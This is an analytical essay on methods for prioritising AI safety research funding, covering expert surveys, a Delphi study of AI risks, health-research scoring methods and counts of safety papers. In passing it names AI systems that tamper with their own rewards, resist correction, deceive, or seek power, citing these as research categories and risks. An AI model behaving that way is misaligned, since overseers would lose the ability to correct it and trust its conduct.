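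Funders should treat such a split differently from twelve lukewarm answers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund favours projects that at least one assessor is excited about, so it might well support the area, while a committee that needs a majority would probably pass over it. O'Brien and colleagues deserve credit for publishing variances for the ten most disputed areas, which also include hardware monitoring and analysis of the circuits inside neural networks.

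### The 29 areas without a score

O'Brien and colleagues left out any area with fewer than three ratings on either question. This removed 29 of the 105 areas, including all 24 under fairness, ethics, accountability, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. The removed areas included methods for auditing AI, for detecting biased outputs and for limiting the concentration of power. They also included tests of whether AI can automate AI research, which the Singapore Consensus covered a year later.

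Leaving the areas out was better than ranking them on one or two opinions, but readers can easily mistake an unscored area for a low-scoring one. A government that limited a call for proposals to the 76 ranked areas would exclude nearly all research on discrimination. It could also say that experts had advised this, even though hardly any had given a view on that research.

O'Brien and colleagues noticed the imbalance before the survey closed. On 22 February 2025 they wrote to 45 more specialists in the categories with few respondents and gave them ten days to reply, but too few did. The definition of importance may have discouraged some of them, because it counts only deaths and monetary damage. The threshold is far below human extinction (one airliner crash would meet it), but testing a benefits chatbot for dialect bias is still unlikely to prevent a hundred deaths. The definition also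 suits sexual deepfakes of children poorly, because the victims' distress counts only if it is given a dollar value.

### Two years and $10m

The tractability question gave a precise budget and deadline, which made it much easier to answer than a vague question about whether an area is promising. This also made the answers specific to one kind of funder. Ten million dollars would have paid for nearly all of NSF's first awards for learning-enabled systems, but only a small part of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025. A funder with $1m or $200m cannot assume that the areas would rank the same way.

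The question's two-year deadline counts against slow research. NSF gave its larger teams up to four years. A respondent who expected an excellent result in year four would have to disagree with the statement, as would one who expected no result at all. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this bias and defend the choice as useful to people who must allocate money soon. The defence is reasonable, particularly for a funder who expects AI to change greatly within a few years, but the result is a ranking of quick research and should be labelled as one.

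IAPS's *Expert Survey* page goes beyond the survey's results when it says that dangerous-capability tests and monitoring are "currently undercapitalized relative to risk". The survey did not ask respondents how much money these areas already receive. Five of the 31 people who favoured them wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented staff. These comments are relevant, but they come from only five people, who may have been hoping for grants.

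### What other surveys asked

Most other expert surveys seem similar but measure something else. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 92 experts about 50 possible safety practices, and 51 experts replied. Nearly all of those who replied agreed that leading AI companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite this as support for their own finding that research on such tests is among the most promising. But an expert can want every company to run a test without thinking that the test needs more research. The survey also gives little basis for ranking the practices, because almost all respondents agreed with almost all of them.

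A newer exercise, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), ranks AI security areas separately by importance and cost-effectiveness. It is based on interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, and the results were refined at a workshop. More than 20 people took part. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, while a free online collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only two of the six most cost-effective areas were also among the ten most important: sharing information about incidents and managing the risks of AI agents.

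Separate lists for importance and cost-effectiveness are more useful to a funder than a single combined score, because a defence ministry can use the first and a small foundation the second. The lists also support the IAPS survey's findings on confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs. It came fourth for importance but outside the top six for cost-effectiveness, and IAPS respondents rated it more important (4.57) than tractable (3.43). Many of the other entries, including the deterrence strategy, are policies or services that a research grant could not buy.

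Some of the people who ran the exercise could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. In the results, standards for high-quality security testing came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this in detail, and RAND, the research organization where several of them work, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for effects of the conflict of interest. Readers can therefore take the conflict into account when judging the result, which they cannot do for the anonymous raters in the IAPS survey.

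Polls on the forums where safety researchers meet have drawn on even narrower groups. In a 2023 poll reported by Justen, Base and Li, organizers at the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote to 54 safety experts, and 19 replied. Most questions were about people and institutions rather than research areas. Respondents thought the field most needed more information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students. Their answers on what share of the effective altruism community's money and talent should go to AI safety ranged from about 20% to 100%.

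The response rate of 35% was more than three times that of the IAPS survey, probably because the organizers knew the people they were writing to. Justen and colleagues warned that the averages are best read as the opinions of experts whom experienced staff at the centre know well. Surveying people the organizers know brings in more replies but from a narrower range of people, and a high response rate does not correct for that narrower range.

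AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned authors at leading machine-learning conferences since 2016, runs by far the broadest surveys of this kind. In 2023, it found that 70% wanted research on reducing the risks of AI to have higher priority. A third said "much more", over twice the share in 2016. In the newest round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the total was 72%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

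If all 1,580 answered the question, the margin of sampling error is only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty comes from the nine in ten who did not reply, who may be less worried about AI or just busier. AI Impacts also thinks its sample under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Still, the people who did not reply would have to hold very different views for the true share to be a small minority rather than 72%.

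A minister can cite the result when asking for a larger safety research budget, but it doesn't help decide how to divide that budget. Respondents did not have to say what should receive less money, and "research on reducing risks" covers both fairness audits and plans to contain superintelligence. AI Impacts asked a great many people this one very general question, while IAPS asked 105 specific questions and had a few people answer each.

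### How global health researchers set priorities

Health researchers faced the same problem earlier, with far more proposals than money and no way of knowing which studies would succeed. Many of them now use a scoring method from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), on subjects from childhood pneumonia to dementia. In outline, it works like this:

1. The organizers state whose health they want to improve, where, and within how many years.
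2. A wide group of researchers proposes questions, and the organizers merge the duplicates.
3. Experts score every question separately on several criteria. The usual five are whether research can answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would reach poor people fairly. Each answer counts as 1 for yes, 0 for no or 0.5 for unsure, and experts leave blank what they don't know.
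4. The organizers average the answers for each criterion and combine the averages into one score. Patients, officials or donors may decide how much each criterion should count.
5. They publish the scores on every criterion and the level of agreement among the experts.

The IAPS survey has no equivalent to the question about delivery. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to assume that someone had implemented the solutions, so an area could receive the highest importance rating even if no company would use the results. This is a serious omission in AI safety, because companies have often failed to use existing safeguards.

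Setting the weights separately also shows where a disagreement about values enters. The numbers below are invented.

| Criterion | Protecting model weights | Finding dialect failures |
|---|---|---|
| Research can answer it | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The solution would work | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Organizations would use it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| It could prevent much harm | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| It would benefit people fairly | 0.3 | 0.9 |
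| Score with equal weights | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Score if harm counts for half | 0.73 | 0.61 |

With equal weights, research on dialect failures ranks higher. If a security ministry gave half the weight to preventing harm and divided the rest equally, the order would reverse. The experts' answers are the same in both cases, so the change clearly comes from the ministry's preference. In the IAPS survey, that preference is built into the definition of severe harm, and nobody can remove it afterwards.

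Proposals also come earlier in the CHNRI method than they did in the IAPS survey. Respondents to the survey suggested 16 research directions missing from its list, but too late for anyone to rate them.

The CHNRI method would not transfer perfectly to AI safety. Health experts can estimate preventable disease from counts of deaths and their causes, but no such count exists for a loss of control over AI. Adding up the scores for each criterion also means that a question research cannot answer may still get a decent total from its other scores. Multiplying them, as O'Brien and colleagues did, moves such a question towards the bottom of the ranking. CHNRI scores are still opinions, however carefully the organizers collect them.

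Users of the method have at least studied how many experts it needs. Sachiyo Yoshida and colleagues (2016) reanalysed an exercise on newborn health and found that the leading priorities changed little once about 45 to 55 experts had scored the list. IAPS recruited 53 experts, roughly enough for a stable ranking, but spread them over so many areas that most areas got only a handful of ratings.

### A survey that could put areas in order

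If answers have a standard deviation of one point, as assumed earlier, each area would need about 75 ratings for a gap of two points, roughly that between first and fifth place, to be statistically significant by the usual test. Covering all 105 areas would take nearly 8,000 ratings. If each participant rated ten areas and one in ten invitees replied, the organizers would have to invite more than 7,000 researchers, which may be more specialists than there are in the world.

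Shortening the list would take far fewer resources. Specialists could first reduce the 105 areas to about 20, keeping at least one from every category so that fairness and privacy were not left out again. Everyone would then rate all 20, which would take about 40 minutes, judging by the time O'Brien and colleagues told respondents to allow. Paying people should improve the response rate. If 53 people rated every area, gaps of about 2.4 points would be large enough to trust. Smaller gaps probably would be too, because a generous rater would raise the scores of all the areas alike.

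The drawback is that people would judge research outside their own field. Short briefings would help, as would a second round in which raters read one another's reasons before revising their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used such rounds with 272 experts, though to rate risks rather than research. Respondents should also mark the areas they work in, so that the organizers can report insiders' and outsiders' ratings separately. If the organizers also asked what $10m and then $50m would achieve, the answers would show which of the hard problems need a larger programme and which need something other than money.

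O'Brien and colleagues could test how stable their ranking is without a new survey. They could draw 53 people at random from their respondents, allowing repeats, recalculate the ranking, and do this a thousand times, then publish how often each area reached the top ten. An area that got there 950 times would deserve more confidence than one that got there 500 times. Even this check would make the top-ranked area's position look more certain than it is, because the three people who rated its importance all gave the same answer.

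Until there is a better survey, this one is most useful for making a shortlist. It gives funders good reason to look at the science of evaluation and the monitoring of AI agents, and it suggests that $10m may not go far in securing model weights. It also identifies several areas where specialists disagree so sharply that funders should hear from both sides. The written comments may be more useful than some of the scores, because they raise concerns that a reader couldn't detect from the promise scores. One respondent feared that forecasting emergent abilities would also help people build more dangerous systems. Another wanted the monitoring of AI agents kept out of direct government control because it resembles surveillance.

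A larger sample would make the order more stable, but experts can agree and still be wrong. The tractability ratings were predictions about a two-year period that ends in early 2027. O'Brien and colleagues also asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area, so someone could soon use those indicators to check whether the highly rated areas advanced further than the rest. The check would be imperfect, because few areas will have received exactly the extra $10m that respondents assumed, but it would provide the first evidence of whether the ratings predict progress.

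## Why a ranking of risks is not a ranking of research

In the IAPS survey, 53 people answered detailed questions about research. A few months later, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland instead asked 272 experts how severe various AI risks would be over the next five years. Saeri and colleagues published the results in June 2026. Even if every rating were accurate, it would be a mistake for a funder to start with the most severe risk and work down until the money ran out, because addressing a severe risk may require a law or a treaty more than a study.

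### Three rounds on 24 risks

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. Its creators collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and found that most fit into 24 categories, including toxic content, fraud, and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

Saeri and colleagues used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading others' comments can clear up misunderstandings. After reading them, one participant changed their rating of how vulnerable schools and universities are to groups of interacting AI agents from minimal to high. But extra rounds can't remove a mistake that the whole panel shares. The researchers also pre-filled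 participants' earlier answers, which saved time but meant that anyone who skimmed the page kept their old rating by default.

Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. *Catastrophic* meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100bn in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They divided the points once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

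The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
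| Competitive dynamics, or a race that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information that AI spreads inadvertently | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show only how much each average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, and don't measure how wrong the whole panel could be. They overlap so much that the order of the first four risks means little.

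Adding the probabilities would also be wrong, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But these categories overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so a funder who credited a biological safeguards project with reducing both risks would count some of its benefit twice.

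Risks with similar severity scores can also differ in how likely they are to end in catastrophe, which matters to funders. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the score is the probability-weighted average of severity levels numbered from 1 to 5. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm, such as a few dozen casualties, scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible harm and catastrophe. That is how false information could score almost as high as dangerous capabilities, although the experts thought it much less likely to end in catastrophe.

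### What the mitigations scenario measures

Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed above 5%. The fall in each risk does not measure what safety work can achieve, nor does the remainder measure the work left for researchers.

One reason is that Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations loosely defined. They feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers without meaning much to the experts. Participants therefore imagined different policies. One, writing about dangerous capabilities, assumed controls on computing power, mandatory tests before release and incident reporting. Another, writing about power centralization, assumed that mitigations "target safety, not competition", which excluded antitrust law, the most obvious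 remedy. The 12% for one risk and the 11% for the other may be based on quite different programmes.

The largest falls were in risks that started high, and Saeri and colleagues give three possible explanations. The experts may have thought these risks easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a risk that starts at 21% may have further to fall than one that starts at 11%. The data cannot separate these explanations. Comparing proportional falls removes some of the third effect, but it is still a poor guide to research. Among the four risks in the table with exact figures, competitive dynamics fell most, by 58%, compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities. Yet one expert thought AI developers could reduce competitive pressure with a little coordination, for example by forming a mutual insurance company and policing one another through it, which would require an agreement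 more than a research discovery.

Mean severity also fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Sensible policy would probably not work about equally well on data centres' energy use and on biological weapons, so some participants may simply have lowered every estimate slightly. One participant noticed a shift of about five percentage points for overreliance on AI and wondered how much of it came from people's preference for round numbers.

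Even a perfectly measured fall in risk would not measure the value of research, because measures that are already practical and cheap mainly need adopting. The risk that remains is just as ambiguous. Dangerous capabilities and environmental harm both stayed at 12%, but one expert wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as AI systems grow and are hard to predict, which points to missing knowledge. Forecasting such abilities was the top-ranked area in the IAPS survey. For environmental harm, the experts worried about the energy and water that data centres use, and one expected no action because of the political situation. More efficient chips would help, but cleaner electricity and planning rules already exist.

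To estimate what research could add, the team would have needed a third scenario, with the same mitigations plus the results of a research programme with a stated cost. The difference between the second and third scenarios would be the programme's benefit if it succeeded. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how tractable any risk is, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on which mitigations work.

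### Eighth by concern, twentieth by severity

All the participants also picked up to three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of participants, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Random picks would have given each risk at most 12.5%, so there was some agreement, but it was limited. Competitive dynamics and false information ranked in the top five by severity but were not among the five most common worries.

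Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and blind trust in their advice, ranked eighth among the experts' worries but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice some risks more outside their own field, or that the severity scale misses part of what worries them. The second explanation seems plausible here. One expert who chose overreliance feared a silent loss of critical judgement that would be very hard to reverse. The scale has columns for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, property damage and loss of privacy, but none for lost skills or dependence.

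A funder who ranked risks by the severity scores would put overreliance near the bottom, and one who ranked them by the worries would put it in the top third. Neither ranking is enough to decide whether to fund research on overreliance. A company could randomly assign users to differently designed chatbots and learn within months which design makes them less dependent. If overreliance is a minor risk, the experiment would be less useful, but it might be cheap enough to be worth doing anyway.

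### A million deaths or $100bn

The scale's most serious problem for a funder is that it counts very different events as equally catastrophic, so job losses and financial scams can get the same score as human extinction. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would reach the catastrophic threshold, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another thought AI-assisted financial scams had already reached it.

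Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10bn to $100bn after six experts tried out the questionnaire, because some risks already cause more than $10bn of damage each year. "Severe" losses end at $10bn, so losses between the two figures fall into neither category. The researchers also concede that the thresholds for different kinds of harm don't match well. For instance, a permanent authoritarian regime may belong in the same category as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

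One participant asked whether to count all the harm that involves AI, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Fraud and cyberattacks were common long before language models, so the choice could greatly change where these risks rank. Someone deciding on research also needs to know how much harm a solution would prevent. If AI security research stopped every AI-assisted fraud, but half the criminals returned to older methods, its benefit would be well below the total loss from AI fraud.

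Saeri and colleagues could fix part of this by asking for separate probabilities of mass death, financial loss and political collapse. A biosecurity funder could then use the estimates for mass death, and a finance ministry could use those for financial loss. They preferred a single scale because participants already had a lot to rate.

### Why forecasters gave much lower numbers

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and experts on the threats. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest is about a sixtieth of their own panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone.

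Part of the gap comes from the definitions. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, roughly 800 times the Delphi threshold, so financial losses alone would not have counted. The choice of forecasters probably matters too. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%.

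The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered through a public form. Only nine of them worked at leading AI companies. People who are alarmed about AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks and to answer a survey about them. The panel's averages may therefore be higher than those of AI researchers in general, though they are not necessarily wrong.

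The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On three tests of language models, domain experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21% to 44%, while superforecasters had given them 7% to 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Predicting test scores is different from predicting deaths, but people who expected slower AI progress may also have underestimated its dangers.

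How much the gap matters depends on the decision. If the Delphi experts exaggerated every risk tenfold, the order of the 24 risks would stay the same, and so would most choices between AI projects. But the exaggeration could reverse a donor's choice between AI safety and malaria prevention. Uneven exaggeration would be a problem even within AI safety, and the study's design makes it likely because different specialists rated different risks and may have been especially worried about their own.

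The disagreement may be more useful for choosing research than any average. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about an AI catastrophe and 11 who were worried, to find out why they disagreed (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the method). If both sides agree that a particular finding would change their minds, a funder can pay researchers to look for it.

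### From power centralization to a question someone can answer

Suppose a foundation has $2m and wants to reduce power centralization, which ranked near the top for both severity and concern. It still needs a question that a researcher could answer and someone who would act on the answer.

The 18% is a poor starting point because it covers too many different scenarios. One expert imagined three large AI companies selling data to a government for surveillance. Another worried about poor countries falling behind because they lack computing power, and a third about large companies squeezing out new laboratories. Nobody gave separate probabilities for these, so the foundation has to choose a cause on other grounds.

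Access to AI chips is one possible cause. A participant from an AI start-up reported trouble renting them from the main cloud providers, which favoured large existing clients, often ones that were also shareholders. If cloud providers favour AI companies they have ties to, they partly decide who can compete. But this is one person's experience. Large clients may get chips sooner because they order more, and a few companies might dominate anyway because training the best models costs so much. If either is the main explanation, the foundation has picked the wrong cause.

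If favouritism is a cause, a competition authority could remedy it by requiring cloud providers to offer similar terms to similar customers. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists competition policy and labour protections among the measures that some risks may need, because guardrails on AI models cannot easily solve problems of market structure. The foundation should first check that the authority lacks evidence, rather than staff, legal powers or political support.

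If the authority doesn't know, the foundation could fund research on whether cloud providers give AI companies they have invested in lower prices or earlier delivery than similar customers when AI chips are scarce, and whether rivals delay or cancel models as a result. Researchers could compare orders of the same size and length from before and after a provider bought a stake. An advantage that appeared only after the investment would be hard to explain by the size of the order. If no advantage appeared, the authority could drop the idea and the foundation could look for another cause.

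The contracts are confidential, though. Start-ups could volunteer theirs, but those with complaints would be the most likely to. An authority that can demand documents would get a less biased sample, so the foundation should secure such an authority's help before paying for the study.

Even a clear research result would not reduce a risk until someone acted on it. The Delphi experts assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers that benefit from favourable terms have little reason to give them up, and one expert thought market concentration had gone so far that only intervention "of unprecedented scale" would reverse it. The MIT team plans to examine whether leading AI developers and large companies are responding in proportion to the experts' concern, which may help funders see where known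 remedies are not being used.

Some invented numbers show how much these later steps matter. Suppose equal access to chips would cut the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 17%. The foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that favouritism is real and important, a 50% chance that the researchers get good data, and a 30% chance that the authority acts on a clear result. The chance that all three happen is 9%, so the study would be expected to cut the risk by 0.09 percentage points. Getting the authority to commit in advance to acting on a clear result might raise the last chance to 60%. That would double the study's expected benefit, even though the risk would be no more severe and the research no better.

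A grant for research on a less severe risk can easily be the better one. The experts ranked overreliance twentieth, but if the chatbot experiment had a 50% chance of leading to design changes that cut the risk of catastrophe from overreliance by half a percentage point, the expected reduction would be 0.25 points, nearly three times that of the study of chips.

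## Measuring which safety problems are neglected

An experiment on overreliance is worth funding only if nobody else is already running it. *Brainrot* (2026), a study of overlooked AI risks, found just 10 papers on threats to thinking skills and mental health, such as deskilling and addiction, among about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. This count may overstate the neglect, because it may leave out research on chatbot dependence published in psychology journals and companies' unpublished tests of safer designs. A funder has to know what the analysts counted and where they looked before it treats a low count as an opportunity.

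### Papers, people, grants and computing time

Papers are the easiest thing to count, because databases hold millions of titles and abstracts and a language model can sort them cheaply. But a two-page proof and a three-year field study each count as one paper, and a failed project may leave none. The number of papers also shows little about their quality. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers it coded. An area with hundreds of papers may still have too few people checking the results.

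Counting researchers comes closer to measuring effort, but the analyst has to decide whether to count someone who spends one day a week on safety as one researcher or a fifth of one. Author lists also leave out company staff who never publish.

Grants show the money directly, but many are hard to assign to an area. When a funder gives a laboratory general support, the laboratory decides how to divide it. Adding up funders' totals can also count the same money twice. For example, NSF's $20m programme on learning-enabled systems included $5m that Open Philanthropy had recommended, so that $5m would appear in both funders' figures.

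Computing time matters for experiments on large models, but measuring safety research by computing time would miss the work of theorists and of people who interview benefit claimants. It is also hard to say which computing time is for safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that training a model on people's ratings began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. A company could count all or none of the computing time used for such training as safety research.

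### Is safety 2% of AI research, or 12%?

The usual starting point is an estimate that about 2% of AI research concerns safety. It comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis evidently published in 2025 by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project run by researchers at Georgetown University. The analysis found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO's first analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, found about 30,000 from 2017 to 2022.

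ETO has since published tables for 2019 to 2024. They list 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. These figures do not fit well with the earlier update, in which 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The American count is lower in the new tables, even though they show American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO has probably changed its data, its classifier or its way of identifying authors' countries, so differences between editions are not reliable evidence of a trend.

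Other studies report much higher shares. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12.5%.

| Study | What counts as safety | Compared with | Share |
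|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Alignment, robustness, explainability, bias and more | AI articles in English worldwide, 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Silva | Work on misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems | Papers at ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| *Brainrot* | A broad range, including harmful information | Papers at leading AI conferences, 2025 | About 12% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability, before and after release | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% or 14.3% |

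The last row has two figures because the published numbers don't quite match. Strauss and colleagues list 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers as all generative AI research. These add up to 8,261, which falls short of the 9,439 total by 1,178, the number of safety papers. Either those counts leave out the safety papers, or the 9,439 total counts them twice and the true share is 14.3%.

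ETO uses one of the broadest definitions of safety but reports the lowest share of research, because it divides by all AI articles worldwide, including the many that apply standard methods to practical problems. The other three studies cover leading conferences or institutions that build and study language models, where an interest in safety is more common. Estimates that safety makes up 2% and 12% of AI research can therefore both be correct.

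In the formula for marginal value, neglectedness depends on an area's own resources, so neither figure measures it. If spending on other AI research doubled while safety spending stayed the same, safety's share would fall by almost half, but another $1m would still raise safety spending by the same percentage. A falling share could still be bad news if the other research creates new dangers, but that would make safety work more important rather than more neglected. According to ETO, the number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, yet safety remained a small part of AI research because the whole field was growing.

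### A minimum for the money

Published grants give a minimum for safety funding. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $351m to technical safety, AI security and building up the field, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund arranged another $35m for all its purposes. Their combined safety funding for the year was therefore between $351m and $386m, depending on how much of the $35m went to safety. Government programmes add to this, but many of their announcements cover several years or mix research with routine testing, so simply adding up the announced amounts would be misleading.

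Companies' spending on their own safety staff and computing could easily be larger. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were more than $12bn. Spending 3% of that on safety would have matched Coefficient Giving's entire $351m. The 3% is an illustration, not an estimate. Still, it shows that any figure for total safety spending depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about a few companies and on whether work such as training a chatbot to be polite counts as safety.

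Even a reliable total for safety funding would be of limited use to a funder choosing between areas, because safety as a whole could receive a billion dollars a year while research on interacting AI agents received almost nothing.

### How the definition changes the result

Suppose a paper describes training a self-driving car's vision system to recognize stop signs in fog. ETO would count it as safety research because robustness is on its list of safety topics. Silva would put it in a separate class for reliability because the vision system is a narrow model, not a highly capable general one. Suppose a second paper describes a filter to stop a chatbot from giving instructions for making weapons. Silva would count that paper as safety research but would probably put a paper on a hate speech filter under ethics, even if the two filters used much the same method.

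Silva's comparison with Roytburg and Miller's study of the safety and ethics communities shows how much such decisions matter. The two studies shared 4,317 papers. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva put only 27.3% in the safety class, or 58.3% in either safety or reliability. Silva classed most of the rest as general machine learning, often because they used safety terms in another sense.

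Anyone can also use Silva's published counts to recompute the share under a different definition. The figures below cover all six years and all ten conferences.

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of 69,290 |
|---|---|---|
| Silva's definition, plus all AI ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| Silva's definition | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| The same, without safeguards such as content filters | 2,058 | 3.0% |
| The same, without interpretability but with safeguards | 1,421 | 2.1% |
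| Only control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |

All the shares come from the same collection of papers, but the largest is more than 200 times the smallest. Excluding content filters makes little difference, while excluding interpretability removes a third of the field. Someone who thinks that understanding a model's inner workings does little for safety will therefore see far more neglect than someone who thinks it is essential.

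People argue about the definition of AI safety because it affects whose concerns look neglected. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of human extinction from AI for more than a decade, wants separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. Yudkowsky says that "broadening definitions is usually foolish". Silva objects to the narrow definition because it leaves out harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in the abstract, though Silva acknowledges that this is partly because most research on social bias went into the ethics class from the start. The language of the papers is a better test, and only three of the 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, whatever their class, described the racial harm in terms of safety.

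The names of narrower areas are also inconsistent. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) found that researchers and companies use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one. For example, Delaney and colleagues gave research on unlearning dangerous knowledge its own category, Silva's figures combine it with other ways of limiting what models can do, and a third review placed it under systems with misunderstood requirements. Of the three, only Delaney and colleagues count papers on unlearning separately, and their count covers just three companies.

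### How much safety research is about ordinary reliability

The third review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), examines whether safety research is mainly about existential risk. They searched two academic databases for AI papers whose title, abstract or keywords included some form of "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened the resulting 2,783 papers down to 383 and sorted those by the risk each one addressed.

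The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a classifier fail. The next largest covered systems that people cannot monitor or understand. The smallest of the eight groups, undesirable behaviour, covered machines that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included a few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that most peer-reviewed safety research continues the ordinary engineering work of making technology reliable. In Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh argued that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers already repairing brittle systems.

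The review is good evidence that a great deal of such work exists, but weaker evidence of its share of the field. Because "robust" was one of the three search words, the search was bound to return many papers on noisy data. It ended on 1 November 2023, covered few papers that had not been peer reviewed, and left out online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Searching those forums for "misaligned" and "takeover" would have given a very different picture of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge most of these limits, but not the effect of searching for "robust".

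### What AI companies publish

Delaney and colleagues had the more practical aim of helping charities and governments avoid wasting money on research that companies will do anyway. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one of 11 areas.

Four areas accounted for 69 of the 80 papers, with 31 on better use of human feedback, 19 on models' inner workings, 10 on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. The other seven areas had 11 papers between them, and two had none. With so few papers, a single one changes an area's share by more than a percentage point. Delaney and colleagues also corrected an earlier version because errors in their code had left out relevant papers.

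They then looked at three reasons a company might do each kind of research: reputation, regulation, and usefulness to its products. Research on human feedback does well on all three because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. Research on stopping AI systems from seeking power does worse. The danger lies mostly in the future, so customers don't reward the work now, and a system that holds back from pursuing its goals may be worth less.

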